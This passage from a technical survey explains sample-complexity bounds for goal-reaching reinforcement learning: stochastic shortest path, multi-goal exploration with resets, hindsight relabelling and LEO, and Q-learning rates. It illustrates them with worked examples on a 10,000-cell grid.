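An agent that will have to reach a cell can avoid this problem because it can list all 10,000 possible reward functions before it starts. It can then use Chen and Zhang's algorithm, which has a bound of about 15 billion episodes. Keeping the chosen goal secret until after exploration does not increase this bound, as long as the agent knows which goals are possible.

When every state is a goal, the episodic product formula gives S²AH³/ε². As with a simulator, this is the rate for all reward functions, not for all single-state goals. The second S in the product formula counts goals, while in the reward-free bound it counts the next states over which an action's transition probabilities can form a hidden pattern. The agent doesn't need to learn those patterns in full to handle ten thousand single-state goals.

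The last table gives the rates for time-inhomogeneous dynamics. Its grid column uses the lowest of the bounds above and includes the log S factor for goals but omits all other logarithms and constants.

| Tasks | What the agent knows while exploring | Episodes for very small ε | Grid at 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The reward | SAH³/ε² | 1.6 billion |
| N tasks, with N polynomial in S, A and H | Only how many tasks there are | SAH³ log N/ε² | 16 trillion |
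| All single-state goals | That the goal will be a state | SAH³ log S/ε² | 15 billion |
| All reward functions | Nothing about the reward | S²AH³/ε² | 16 trillion |

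## What if there is no deadline and the agent does not know which goals it can reach?

In most of the results so far, a deadline or a discount factor limits how much a bad policy can lose. In the grid, the worst possible loss was 100 steps. Without either limit, a bad policy can keep the agent wandering forever, so the loss is unbounded. Theorists call the task of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, with no time limit, the stochastic shortest path problem. If every step costs the same and the learner has a simulator, the bound has the same form as before, with the length of the longest optimal trip in place of the horizon. Without a simulator, an agent can discover which goals lie within L steps of its start and learn to reach all of them. For small ε, this takes about L³SA/ε² steps, provided the agent can return to the start whenever it wants.

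### One goal, no deadline

In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a known cost between 0 and 1. The goal is a state that the agent never leaves and where every action has cost 0. A policy's expected cost is the average total cost before the agent reaches the goal, and its hitting time is the average number of steps it takes to get there. In the grid, every step has cost 1, so the two are equal.

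Let B be the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state, and let c be the lowest cost of any single action. The best policy's hitting time can't exceed B/c, because each step costs at least c. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, proved that a learner with a simulator needs about

SAB³ / (cε²)

queries to find an ε-optimal policy, up to logarithms, and that no learner can do better on the hardest problems. Two of the three factors of B come from the range of the costs. The third, together with 1/c, is the bound on the hitting time, which does the work of a horizon.

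With c = 1, the formula becomes B³SA/ε². If the goal is in a corner of the grid and the trip from the opposite corner takes 250 steps on average, including slips, the formula gives 25 billion queries, about 16 times as many as with a discount factor of 0.99. For a goal in the middle, with a longest trip of 125 steps, it gives 3.1 billion. These figures are extrapolations, because the proofs assume a tolerance below one step and the tolerance here is the usual 5. The algorithm queries every state-action pair equally often, so one dataset can again be used for every goal, with a logarithmic increase in its size. The dataset has to be large enough for the goal with the longest trips.

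*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2021) gave the first bounds for this problem. It explains why the plug-in approach isn't safe here. Without a discount factor, errors in the estimated probabilities can add up for as long as the agent travels. The paper's basic lemma gives a guarantee only when η times the policy's estimated cost is at most 2c, where η is a bound on the total error in the estimated probabilities for each action. For a trip of 250 steps, η must be at most 0.008. With too few samples to meet that limit, a policy that reaches the goal in the estimated model might never reach it in reality, or the estimated model might contain no route to the goal.

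Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm therefore plans in the most favourable model consistent with the data, in which a route always exists. Their bound has an extra factor of Γ, the number of possible next states (5 in the grid), which is written as C in Dann and Brunskill's bound.

Chen and colleagues removed this factor with an artificial deadline. If the agent hasn't arrived after H steps, it incurs a final cost, and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest total cost, including this final one. The learner doesn't know B, so it starts with a small guess and doubles it until the estimated costs are well below the guess. The agent then uses the resulting policy without a deadline, restarting the policy every H steps. This works if the expected cost of a run from any state is no more than the final cost, because an agent that fails to arrive then starts a new run instead of incurring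 the final cost, and the new run's expected cost is no higher.

### When waiting costs nothing

Low-cost actions make the problem harder because they can take many steps to reach the goal. Suppose one action costs 1 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal at each try, while another costs 0.01 and has a 0.01% chance. Repeating either action until it reaches the goal costs 100 on average, but the first takes an average of 100 steps and the second takes 10,000. If the second action's chance were 0.0105% instead, its expected total cost would fall to about 95. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 4 million tries, compared with 40,000 for the same relative difference in the first action's chance.

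The learner has to make those 4 million tries even if the fast action is best, because it can't otherwise rule out the slow one. This is why the bound contains B/c instead of the best policy's hitting time. If the learner knows in advance that the best policy takes at most T steps on average, T replaces B/c in the bound when T is smaller.

If an action can have zero cost, some problems become impossible to learn. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example with two states besides the goal. In the first state, the agent can go straight to the goal at a cost of 1/2, or it can take a zero-cost action that seems to leave it where it is. In the second state, every action leads to the goal at a cost of 1.

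Suppose the learner has tried the free action a million times and it has never led anywhere. The action may still lead to the goal once in 100 million tries, in which case the agent should keep taking it and incur no cost. But it may instead lead to the second state, just as rarely, and then the agent should accept a cost of 1/2 at once to avoid a cost of 1 later. A million tries miss either event 99% of the time. Whichever policy the learner returns, it loses 1/2 in one of the two cases. Because the event could always be rarer, no finite number of samples can guarantee a loss below 1/2.

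An agent that never has to commit to one policy can do better, since it can try the free action for a while and then switch to the costly one. Its regret stays bounded even when c = 0. But Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that picking one of its past policies at random doesn't turn this regret bound into a PAC bound the way it does for episodes with a deadline. The agent may change its policy partway to the goal, and no single policy it used is guaranteed to reach the goal on its own.

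One solution is to compare the learner only with policies that take at most T steps on average. The number of queries is then about TSAB²/ε², where B is the cost of the best policy within that limit. That policy may have to choose actions at random. For example, suppose one action costs 1 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 0 and reaches it with probability 1/3. With a limit of 2 steps on average, the best policy takes the zero-cost action with probability 3/4 at each step.

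A penalty on every step avoids the difficulty, because waiting always adds to the total and a policy that never reaches the goal accumulates an infinite penalty. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 on arrival, with no discounting or deadline, every policy that is sure to reach the goal earns the same total, however slow it is.

### Getting lost without a simulator

An agent that has to travel to collect its data faces another problem, which step costs don't solve. Suppose a very rare slip drops the agent into a chain of 20 rooms. In each room, one of four doors leads onward to the goal, and the other three lead back to the first room. An agent that knows which doors to take gets out in 20 steps, but one that guesses takes about 1.5 trillion on average. Even if the slip happens only once in 100 billion trips, guessing adds about 15 steps to the average trip, which is three times the tolerance.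 To do better, the agent must learn which doors lead onward, and it would need about 100 billion trips to reach the first room even once.

Chen and colleagues use the same idea to prove that an agent without a simulator can need on the order of A^B/ε samples (or A^(S−3)/ε, if there are few states). For an MDP with the grid's number of actions and B = 250, that is more than 10¹⁵⁰ samples. The grid itself is far easier, because a lost agent that moves at random will reach any given cell within roughly 100,000 steps.

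The number of samples needed is no longer exponential if the agent can always reach the goal at a fixed cost J, for example by calling a technician to carry the robot there, because being lost then costs at most J. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm whose sample bound has the same main term as with a simulator, SAB³/(cε²), plus a second term of BJ⁴S²A²/(c³ε). The corresponding term in their lower bound is only J/ε. In the grid with B = 250, J = 1,000 and a tolerance of 5, the second term is 8 × 10²² and its lower-bound counterpart is 200, so the number of extra samples needed because the agent can get lost is still very uncertain.

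Optimism alone doesn't determine when the agent should call the technician, because an optimistic agent always estimates that it can reach the goal at lower cost by itself. Its estimates are most optimistic in places where it has no data. The algorithm therefore forces a call whenever the number of times the agent has tried some action reaches a power of two, or when a run has lasted too long.

### Why many goals call for a reset

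Suppose the agent has to learn to reach every state that is within L steps of its start, on average, but doesn't know which states these are. With one goal, a trip ends when the agent arrives, and the agent goes back to the start. Cai, Ma and Du (2022) note in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* that trips have no such natural end when there are many goals, because the goal of one trip is only a stop on the way to another. Work on this problem therefore usually gives the agent an extra action, called a reset, that returns it to the start from any state. In the earlier sections, the agent returned to the start automatically at the end of each episode.

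*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* proves that leaving out the reset can make the number of steps exponentially larger. In its example, the agent normally goes from the start to a waiting state, and from there to the goal within about L steps. But on rare trips, for example one in a million, it arrives at a junction instead. One action there, unknown to the agent, leads straight to the goal. All the others lead to a swamp, from which the agent takes 2 million steps on average to reach the goal.

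A wrong choice at the junction thus adds 2 steps to the average trip, which exceeds the tolerance of one step. The agent therefore has to learn the right action, and it needs about a million trips just to find the junction. If the junction is rarer and the swamp correspondingly slower, the average loss is still 2 steps, but the agent needs even longer to find the junction. With a reset, the agent can leave the swamp immediately and start again, so not knowing the right action adds almost nothing to the average trip.

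### Practising on the most uncertain goal

AdaGoal, the method in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, decides which goal the agent should practise next. For every possible goal, it keeps an optimistic estimate of the distance from the start and an upper bound on the error of that estimate. At first all the distances are short and all the errors are large. The agent then repeats the following steps:

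1. Among the goals with an estimated distance of at most L, choose the one with the largest error bound.
2. Follow the optimistic policy for that goal for a fixed number of steps.
3. Reset, and use the new transitions to update the estimates for all goals.

The agent stops when every goal with an estimated distance of at most L has an error bound of at most ε. It then returns these goals with a policy for reaching each one. The returned goals include every state within L steps of the start and none farther away than L + ε.

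The agent has no reason to keep practising an easy goal, since it soon knows the distance to it well. A goal that is too far away drops out once its estimated distance rises above L. The goals it still practises are mostly at the edge of the region it can reach reliably. In a test on a grid of 52 cells with L = 40, four cells formed a second room that the agent could enter with a probability of only 0.001 per attempt. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent learned to ignore these four cells and concentrated on the farthest cells of the first room.

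Each attempt has to be much longer than L, because a policy that takes L steps on average sometimes takes far longer. For L = 100 and a tolerance of one step, the algorithm's formula gives about 5,100 steps per attempt. The final policies also use the reset, returning the agent to the start to try again if it hasn't reached its goal by the end of an attempt.

The proof bounds the total number of steps by about

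L³SA/ε² + L³S²A/ε

apart from logarithms. The first term is the larger one when ε is below 1/S. In the grid with L = 100 and a tolerance of 5, it is 1.6 billion steps, but the second is 80 trillion. As with the earlier exploration bounds, the formula that matches the lower bound applies only to tolerances far smaller than anyone would need in the grid.

The lower bound needs only one goal. The agent waits at the start for about L/2 steps until chance takes it to a decision state. There it picks an action that leads to the goal about half the time and otherwise back to the start. With L = 100, a trip takes 100 steps on average, and an action that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% shortens it to 91. Finding this action takes about 400 tries per state-action pair, and the agent has to wait about 50 steps before each try. The tries give a factor of L²/ε² and the waiting gives the third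 L. (Earlier hard examples trapped the agent in a bad state until the end of the episode, which a reset would prevent.)

For small ε, learning to reach every goal within L steps therefore takes no more samples than learning to reach the hardest one, up to logarithmic factors. This is because AdaGoal uses the same data for all goals, as the learner with a simulator does.

If nobody has specified L, the agent can try L = 2, 4, 8 and so on. The number of samples needed grows with the cube of L, so all the earlier rounds together use only about a seventh as many samples as the last one.

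### A world too large to explore

In AdaGoal's bound, S counts every state, including those far beyond the radius L. An agent with a radius of 20 steps in a corner of the grid can reach only 231 cells if its moves never fail, but S is still 10,000. In a large building or on the open internet, S might be extremely large or even infinite. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) proposed a version of the problem in which the number of samples needed depends on the states the agent can reach.

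Such a bound isn't possible for every state within L steps. For example, the first step might take the agent to one of a thousand rooms at random, all of which lead to the same hall. The agent can always reach the hall in two or three steps, but it can't reliably reach any particular room, because that would take about a thousand resets. It may have to learn what to do in every room to learn the way to the hall. Lim and Auer showed that when the route runs through states like these, exploration can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of states within reach.

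They therefore ask the agent to learn only the states it can reach through others it has already mastered. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that one can build this set layer by layer. The first layer contains only the start. The next adds every state the agent can reach within L steps on average if it resets whenever it leaves the first layer, and so on until no new states appear. In the grid, the set spreads outward from the start and should eventually contain almost every cell within L steps. In the building with a thousand rooms, the set contains only the start, so the agent never has to learn about the hall.

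*Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) presents DisCo, an algorithm that follows this definition closely. It keeps a list of mastered states with a policy for reaching each one. In every round, the agent travels to each mastered state, tries each action there until it has enough samples, and records any new states it sees. It then uses the estimated dynamics to compute the shortest optimistic route to each promising new state. If the closest one is within L steps, the agent adds it to the list. Otherwise, it stops exploring and recomputes all its policies from the full dataset.

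Its main term is L⁵SΓA/ε² steps, where S now counts only the states the agent can reach in this incremental way within L + ε steps. Γ appears because the algorithm estimates all the transition probabilities uniformly well. With estimates this accurate, the agent can use the same data to plan routes between the start and any mastered state under any positive step costs, so DisCo is roughly the goal-reaching counterpart of reward-free exploration.

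Cai and colleagues then reduced the number of samples needed with an algorithm called VALAE. It first runs DisCo with a very loose tolerance to find which states are within reach, and replaces all other states with a single state whose only action is a reset. Then, for each goal in turn, the agent repeatedly follows its current optimistic policy and compares the average cost of reaching the goal with the predicted cost. If the two are close, it keeps the policy and moves to the next goal. Otherwise, it uses the new data to compute a better policy. This concentrates the samples where they affect the routes, whereas DisCo tries every action equally often.

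### LSA/ε² or L³SA/ε²?

For VALAE, Cai and colleagues give a main term of LSA/ε² and a lower bound of the same form. Both seem to contradict AdaGoal's lower bound of L³SA/ε², but the difference lies in the meaning of ε. Cai and colleagues use a relative tolerance, a fraction x of L. Since x = ε/L,

LSA/x² = LSA/(ε/L)² = L³SA/ε².

The meaning of S also differs, and this time the difference is real. The table shows the main terms with both kinds of error. The last column is for the grid with L = 20, a tolerance of one step (5% of L), and an agent that starts in a corner. For simplicity, it counts the cells the agent could reach if its moves never failed, but still uses Γ = 5. LAE is the algorithm from the 2023 paper on layers.

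| Algorithm | Error of xL steps | Error of ε steps | States that S counts | In the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCo | L³SΓA/x² | L⁵SΓA/ε² | Incrementally reachable within L + ε (253) | 16 billion |
| VALAE | LSA/x² | L³SA/ε² | Incrementally reachable within 2L (861) | 28 million |
| LAE | LSΓA/x² | L³SΓA/ε² | Incrementally reachable within L + ε (253) | 40 million |
| AdaGoal | LSA/x² | L³SA/ε² | All states (10,000) | 320 million |
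| Lower bound of Cai and colleagues | LSA/x² | L³SA/ε² | Incrementally reachable within L (231) | 7 million |

VALAE counts states up to 2L steps away because its first stage is imprecise. This hardly matters in the grid, where doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of cells. But in a maze that branches in two at every step, about 2 million states lie within 20 steps and 2 trillion within 40. LAE avoids this problem. Under an extra assumption about how clearly the layers are separated, its bound also drops the factor of Γ and matches the lower bound. LAE works even if the number of states is infinite.

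The lower-order terms change the comparison again. VALAE's add up to about 25 billion steps in this example, most of it spent before it turns to individual goals. DisCo's full bound is about 18 billion, so the older algorithm comes out slightly ahead. AdaGoal's second term is 3.2 trillion because it contains the square of all 10,000 states. (Later papers also disagree about Lim and Auer's original bound. Tarbouriech and colleagues present the factor of Γ as an extra cost of DisCo, while Chen and colleagues include it in the original bound as well.)

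LAE also gives a stronger guarantee for nearby goals. Suppose L is 100 and x is 5%. For a goal 10 steps from the start, Lim and Auer's criterion allows a policy to take up to 105 steps. The criterion that DisCo and VALAE meet allows 15. LAE's criterion allows 10.5, because the permitted error is 5% of the distance to that goal.

### If there is no reset

A real robot may have no reset, but it can often get from any state to any other. The average time it needs to recover from a mistake is then at most the diameter D, which is the average travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, using the fastest route. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to turn any algorithm for a simulator into one for an agent that has to travel between states.

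The simulator algorithm specifies how many samples it wants from each state-action pair. The travelling agent treats all states that still need samples as goals and takes the optimistic shortest route to any of them. On arrival, it tries an action that it hasn't tried often enough, and then it sets off again. To collect N samples in all, it needs about

ND + D^(3/2)S²A steps.

The first term accounts for travelling up to D steps to collect each sample, and the second for learning the way. The first is unavoidable in the worst case, since all the samples might have to come from the state that is hardest to reach.

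For the corner goal at the start of this section, a learner with a simulator needed 25 billion queries. With D = 250, the travelling agent needs at most about 6 trillion steps to collect the same data, plus 1.6 trillion to learn the routes. The 6 trillion figure is surely too high for the grid. Every cell needs samples, so until late in the process the agent can nearly always find a useful action to try within a step or two.

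If the agent must be able to travel from any state to any other, under any positive step costs, the method's main term is D⁴ΓSA/ε², according to *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*. In the grid, this is about 31 trillion steps. AdaGoal with a reset and L = 250 has a main term of 25 billion steps, but its guarantee covers only trips that begin at the start state. A robot that has just delivered something to one shelf might therefore have to return to the start before going to the next shelf.

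## Do practical algorithms share experience across goals?

Some do, but most share only a little of it. To avoid collecting separate data for each goal, an algorithm must use every transition to improve its estimates for every goal. A learner with a model does this automatically, because it plans for each goal with the same estimated dynamics. A learner without a model has to relabel its data, treating a transition from a trip to one goal as if the agent had been heading for another. In the grid, each move could then produce 10,000 updates. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that most modern algorithms update for only one goal or a few, because the obvious way of updating for all of them takes too much computing time. Their method updates for all goals in little computing time when the list of goals is finite and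 not too long.

### One move, many updates

Suppose the agent takes action a in cell s and arrives in cell s′. For every goal g, Q-learning can then make the update

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a, g) + η [−1 + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and the step size η determines how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. If s′ is the goal itself, the trip is over and the maximum counts as zero.

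To apply this rule, the agent only has to know what reward each goal would have given, not which goal it was pursuing. Rules like this are called off-policy, because an agent can use them to learn about the best policy from moves that another policy chose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular alternative, is on-policy. It adjusts a policy using data from that policy's recent behaviour, so a trip to the north-east corner provides no valid update for the south-west corner.

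Updating for all goals is an old idea. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, which updated a separate value table for each goal after every transition. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes it as a relative of Q-learning for tasks where the agent must reach a goal as soon as possible. DG-learning outperformed Q-learning in a fairly large artificial environment with random outcomes.

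Tables become impractical when there are too many states and goals to list. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced them with a single function that takes both the state and the goal as input. This function can estimate values for goals the agent has hardly practised, if they resemble goals it has practised. But updating it for all goals takes a lot of computation, since a neural network of this kind has to process each transition again for every goal.

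### Relabelling with what the agent achieved

Hindsight experience replay avoids most of this work by choosing a state that the agent reached as the new goal. After an attempt, the algorithm stores the transitions twice, once with the original goal and once with the new one. If an agent sets out for the north-east corner and ends up in the middle of the grid, the second copy records a successful trip to the middle.

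*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a target. With more than 40 bits, standard algorithms fail because the agent never gets a reward other than −1. Rewarding the agent for visiting new states doesn't help, because 40 bits have about a trillion combinations. With relabelling, at least half of the replayed attempts contain a success.

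Sharing data can't fully explain this result. If the agent stored its values in a table, most of the relabelled successes would fill in entries for combinations of state and goal it would never see again. A neural network can generalize to new combinations because flipping a given bit has the same effect whatever the other bits are. The bounds in the earlier sections cover only the gain from sharing data, not this generalization.

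Choosing the goal after seeing the outcome also introduces a bias when outcomes are random. Suppose a jump lands on a shelf one time in ten and otherwise on the floor. The algorithm relabels the one success with the shelf as its goal and the nine failures with the floor as theirs. The relabelled data for the shelf contain one success and no failures, so the jump looks certain to work. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023) likewise caution in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods* that some methods that learn from achieved goals are unsound under uncertainty. Updating for every goal avoids the bias, because the nine landings on the floor also count as failures to reach the shelf.

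In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios and colleagues (2025) added hindsight replay to a version of AlphaZero, which learns from a search over possible moves. The number of relabelled samples affected performance more than any other setting. The agent rarely saw a success when there were too few, and it forgot earlier experience and became unstable when there were too many. In one task, eight relabelled samples worked best, and adding more slowed learning.

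### All goals in a single pass

Matthews and colleagues call their method Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). Its network takes only the state as input and outputs a table of Q-values, with one row for each goal and one column for each action. One pass for s and another for s′ are enough to update all the rows together. To act, the agent looks up the row for its given goal. For the grid, the network would need 40,000 outputs.

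The experiments tested LEO on Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode and shows the agent only part of it. The 512 goals include holding exactly four pieces of wood, standing next to a cow, making a diamond pickaxe and reaching the lower levels of a dungeon. The agent can check each goal from what it sees. Training with LEO was 34% slower than with ordinary single-goal updates, but 264 times as fast as with naive relabelling, which makes 512 copies of every transition. If a single-goal run took a day, LEO would take about a day and a half, and naive relabelling about a year.

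On a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, there was little need to share experience across goals. PPO did fairly well with one goal at a time, and LEO did worse than PQN (a neural-network form of Q-learning) with hindsight replay. On the full game, PPO and PQN both did poorly and hindsight replay helped only slightly, while LEO did much better.

To separate the effect of the number of goals from the difficulty of the game, Matthews and colleagues also trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals, for a billion steps each. PPO's average success rate fell steadily as the subset grew, while LEO's stopped falling at around 150 goals. This roughly matches the theory, since an algorithm that updates for one goal at a time has to divide a fixed amount of experience among its goals, whereas LEO can use all of it for each one. But the experiment measured success after a fixed number of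 steps, not the number of steps needed for a given accuracy, so it can't show whether the number of steps PPO needs grows in proportion to the number of goals. PPO's network also shares some knowledge between goals, which should make the growth slower than proportional.

Having more goals sometimes helped. Agents learned to make a stone pickaxe more reliably when they had a larger set of goals, probably because some of the extra goals were steps toward it. Theory that assumes a simulator doesn't capture this benefit, because a learner that can query any state doesn't need help reaching it.

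LEO did worse than the simpler methods on many easy goals. A network that receives the goal as input can devote all its computation to that goal, but LEO's network computes values for all 512 goals and uses only one goal's values. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it on the same data. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two networks' Q-values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's. If the agent has never reached a goal when told to pursue it, the ordinary network's values for that goal are close to zero, so LEO's values determine what the agent does. Once the agent starts to succeed, the ordinary network learns from those successes, and its values largely determine the agent's actions.

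This happened with collecting coal, which the LEO network learned to do early but never did well. The ordinary network became good at it, although it never learned to do it when trained alone. The combined method did well on both easy and hard goals, and a version that uses LEO to guide PPO had the best overall results on both games.

Sharing data didn't solve exploration, however. After a billion steps, the combined version based on PQN still had a success rate that rounds to zero on about two thirds of the 512 goals. If the agent has never come across a diamond, relabelling its experience for "collect a diamond" produces only failures.

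LEO's value estimates also often diverged until Matthews and colleagues limited them to between 0 and 1. LEO's performance fell gradually when they updated only a random share of the goals at each step, although the combined version needed only about 60% of them. The output layer also limits how many goals the method can handle, so for a simulated ant that had to reach points in a maze, they replaced the continuous range of goals with a grid of points. LEO then beat all the other methods in a small maze, but in a larger one it was about level with hindsight replay and with contrastive RL, which learns to distinguish states the agent later reached from randomly chosen ones.

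Such comparisons also depend on what counts as reaching a goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that earn a reward on every visit to the goal, agents that must be there at an exact time, and agents that must arrive before a deadline. It proves that the best policies for these can differ, just as the best route can differ depending on whether an agent is penalized for each step or given an undiscounted reward on arrival. Contrastive RL is designed for repeated visits, so a test that scores only arrival may put it at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how well it uses data.

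### What a failed attempt can reveal

Relabelling can help even if only one goal matters. In *How Does Goal Relabeling Improve Sample Efficiency?*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2024) prove this with a kind of combination lock. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each of d steps, and the state records its choices. A hidden sequence determines which choices are right. At the end, the state becomes a row of marks, 1 for each right choice and 0 for each wrong one. The target goal is a row of ones.

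Suppose d = 2 and the hidden sequence is (2, 1). The agent tries (2, 2) and ends in state (1, 0) because only its first choice was right. The table shows what the agent can conclude about the four possible sequences.

| Possible sequence | Predicted final state after trying (2, 2) | Ruled out with the target goal alone | Ruled out with all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No | Yes |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | No | Yes |
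| (2, 1), the true one | (1, 0) | No | No |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |

After a failed attempt, a learner that checks only whether it reached the target goal can rule out one sequence. A learner that also checks whether it reached (1, 0) can rule out every sequence inconsistent with the result. In a 100-step episode, the lock has 98 choices and about 3 × 10²⁹ possible sequences. The first learner has to try them almost one by one, while the second needs only one attempt.

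Zheng and colleagues turned this into a general algorithm called GOALIVE. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is a complete goal-conditioned Q-function, and it assumes that one of them is correct. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the remaining hypothesis that predicts the highest value for the target goal, and follow its policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Compare the value predicted before each move with the reward plus the value predicted after it. The average difference is called the Bellman error.
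3. If the errors for the target goal are small, stop and return this policy.
4. Otherwise, choose a step of the episode where the error is large and collect more episodes. Discard every hypothesis whose Bellman error at that step is large for any goal at all.

Relabelling happens in the last step, where it allows hypotheses to be checked against goals other than the target. An earlier algorithm, OLIVE, checks only the target goal at that step, so it discards fewer hypotheses with the same data.

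GOALIVE needs about H³D²/ε² episodes, apart from logarithms of the numbers of hypotheses and goals. D measures how many times a new policy can reveal an error that the earlier data didn't. For the lock, D is 1 with all goals and at least 2^d − 1 with only the target. But the constants are so large that the proof requires more than a trillion episodes even for the 98-choice lock.

Hindsight replay can be seen as an approximation to finding the goal with the largest error. It takes less computation because it checks only the goal that the agent achieved. Zheng and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are deterministic and only the final state earns a reward, no other goal gives a larger error at the last move. When outcomes are random, a single episode can be misleading. If a move leads to either of two states with equal probability, the correct hypothesis predicts 0.5 for both, but each attempt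 reaches only one of them, so both predictions appear to be off by 0.5. GOALIVE therefore averages over many episodes before it selects the goal with the largest error.

The exponential gap depends on a narrow definition of a model-free algorithm, in which the learner sees a state only through the values that its hypotheses assign to it. With the target goal alone, every failed final state has value zero, so the learner cannot tell them apart. A learner that recorded the final state would solve the lock after one attempt. GOALIVE's hypotheses also contain much information about the dynamics, because each one specifies which final states the agent can reach from any point. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a goal-conditioned value function can be as complex as the dynamics, or more so. They prefer it to a dynamics model because planning with an inaccurate model can compound the errors.

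### Is the lack of a model the obstacle?

Pinon and colleagues use a similar lock to prove a lower bound for a much wider class of methods, including some that have a model. In half the episodes the agent has no control, and a third of those end in the rewarding state by chance. In the other half it faces the lock. An agent that moves at random therefore sees the rewarding state in one episode in six, but almost never learns how to get there by its own choices.

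The goal-conditioned algorithm first acts at random and records a final state that gave a reward. It then learns to predict which action the agent took from the current state and the final state. In the lock, a mark in the third position shows whether the third choice was right, so the algorithm can easily learn this prediction from failed attempts. Finally, it takes the actions predicted for the rewarding state. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in the horizon H, whereas methods in the wider class need on the order of 2^H calls to the environment or a simulator.

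This class includes Q-learning, PPO and tree search, which plans by trying out sequences of moves in a simulator. Even a perfect simulator doesn't help the search much if only one sequence in 3 × 10²⁹ earns a reward. If the simulator is a model the agent has learned, the bound applies to computing time, not experience. Planners that examine the model's structure instead of just running it can avoid the bound, as can universal value functions. Whether an algorithm has a model therefore matters less than whether it learns from the states it reached.

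The proof assumes that the learning method sees each new state only through functions that treat all parts of the state alike, so the method cannot tell one failed final state of the lock from another. Pinon and colleagues show that ordinary neural networks treat the parts alike, on average over their random starting weights. In their experiments, versions of Q-learning and PPO soon failed as the horizon grew, even with 50,000 episodes, while the goal-conditioned method still succeeded at much longer horizons with 1,000. The test favoured the goal-conditioned method because the final state shows which choices were right.

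Both locks are consistent with the tabular bounds, because their number of states grows exponentially with the horizon, and so does any bound proportional to S. In the grid, where a table is practical, lacking a model has a much smaller effect.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that plain Q-learning with a simulator needs about

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

queries to estimate the Q-values to within ε, up to logarithms. They also found an MDP with four states and two actions on which it can't avoid the fourth power. The best possible rate has the third power, so in the grid Q-learning needs about 100 times as many samples as the plug-in approach.

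This is because the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. If two moves are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 steps, the higher estimate is on average about 2.8 steps too optimistic. Q-learning uses this maximum to update the previous cell, so the error spreads backward along the route. A small step size η reduces the noise, but the initial errors then shrink by a factor of only 1 − η(1−γ) per round. In the grid, the theorem requires a step size of about 0.000025, which means about 4 million rounds of 40,000 queries. (These figures extend the theorem to a tolerance of 5 steps, although it only covers tolerances of up to one step.) With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same method achieves the third power.

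Model-free methods can remove the extra factor. Li, Cai and colleagues cite variance-reduced Q-learning, whose sample complexity grows with only the third power of the horizon. It achieves this by estimating changes from a reference table, much like the algorithm of Sidford and colleagues.

If Q-learning updates every goal's table with the same samples, the number of samples it needs also grows only logarithmically with the number of goals, G, by the same union bound as for the plug-in approach. The same is true of UCBZero, a model-free algorithm by Zhang and colleagues. The next table gives the number of queries needed to estimate the grid's Q-values to within 5 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Turning these values into a policy with the same guarantee may take more queries.

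| Method | Goals updated per transition | One goal | 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in approach | All | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | All | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Plain Q-learning | All | 160 billion | 160 billion |
| Plain Q-learning | Only the current one | 160 billion | 1,600 trillion |

Plain Q-learning needs 100 times more samples because of its update rule, and 10,000 times more if it uses each move to learn about only one goal. With all-goals updates, it needs only a hundredth of the 16 trillion samples in the product formula, even though the number it needs grows faster with the horizon.

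In exchange, it needs much more computation. Updating 10,000 goals after each of 160 billion queries takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ updates, whereas the plug-in approach can plan for all the goals with about 2.3 trillion multiplications. A network like LEO's reduces the time by updating the goals together, but it isn't guaranteed to be as accurate as a table.

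## Can subgoals and abstraction lower the cost?

An agent that has to cross a large building can choose which door to go through next and treat the walk to that door as a smaller problem. Subgoals like this can lower the number of samples the agent needs, mostly by making experience easier to reuse. The agent can learn to cross one room and then do the same in a hundred identical rooms. In the worst case, dividing a long task into fewer, longer steps saves almost no data by itself. But it helps neural networks a great deal, because their value estimates lose accuracy when passed back over many steps, and more data doesn't fix that.

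### A maze of identical rooms

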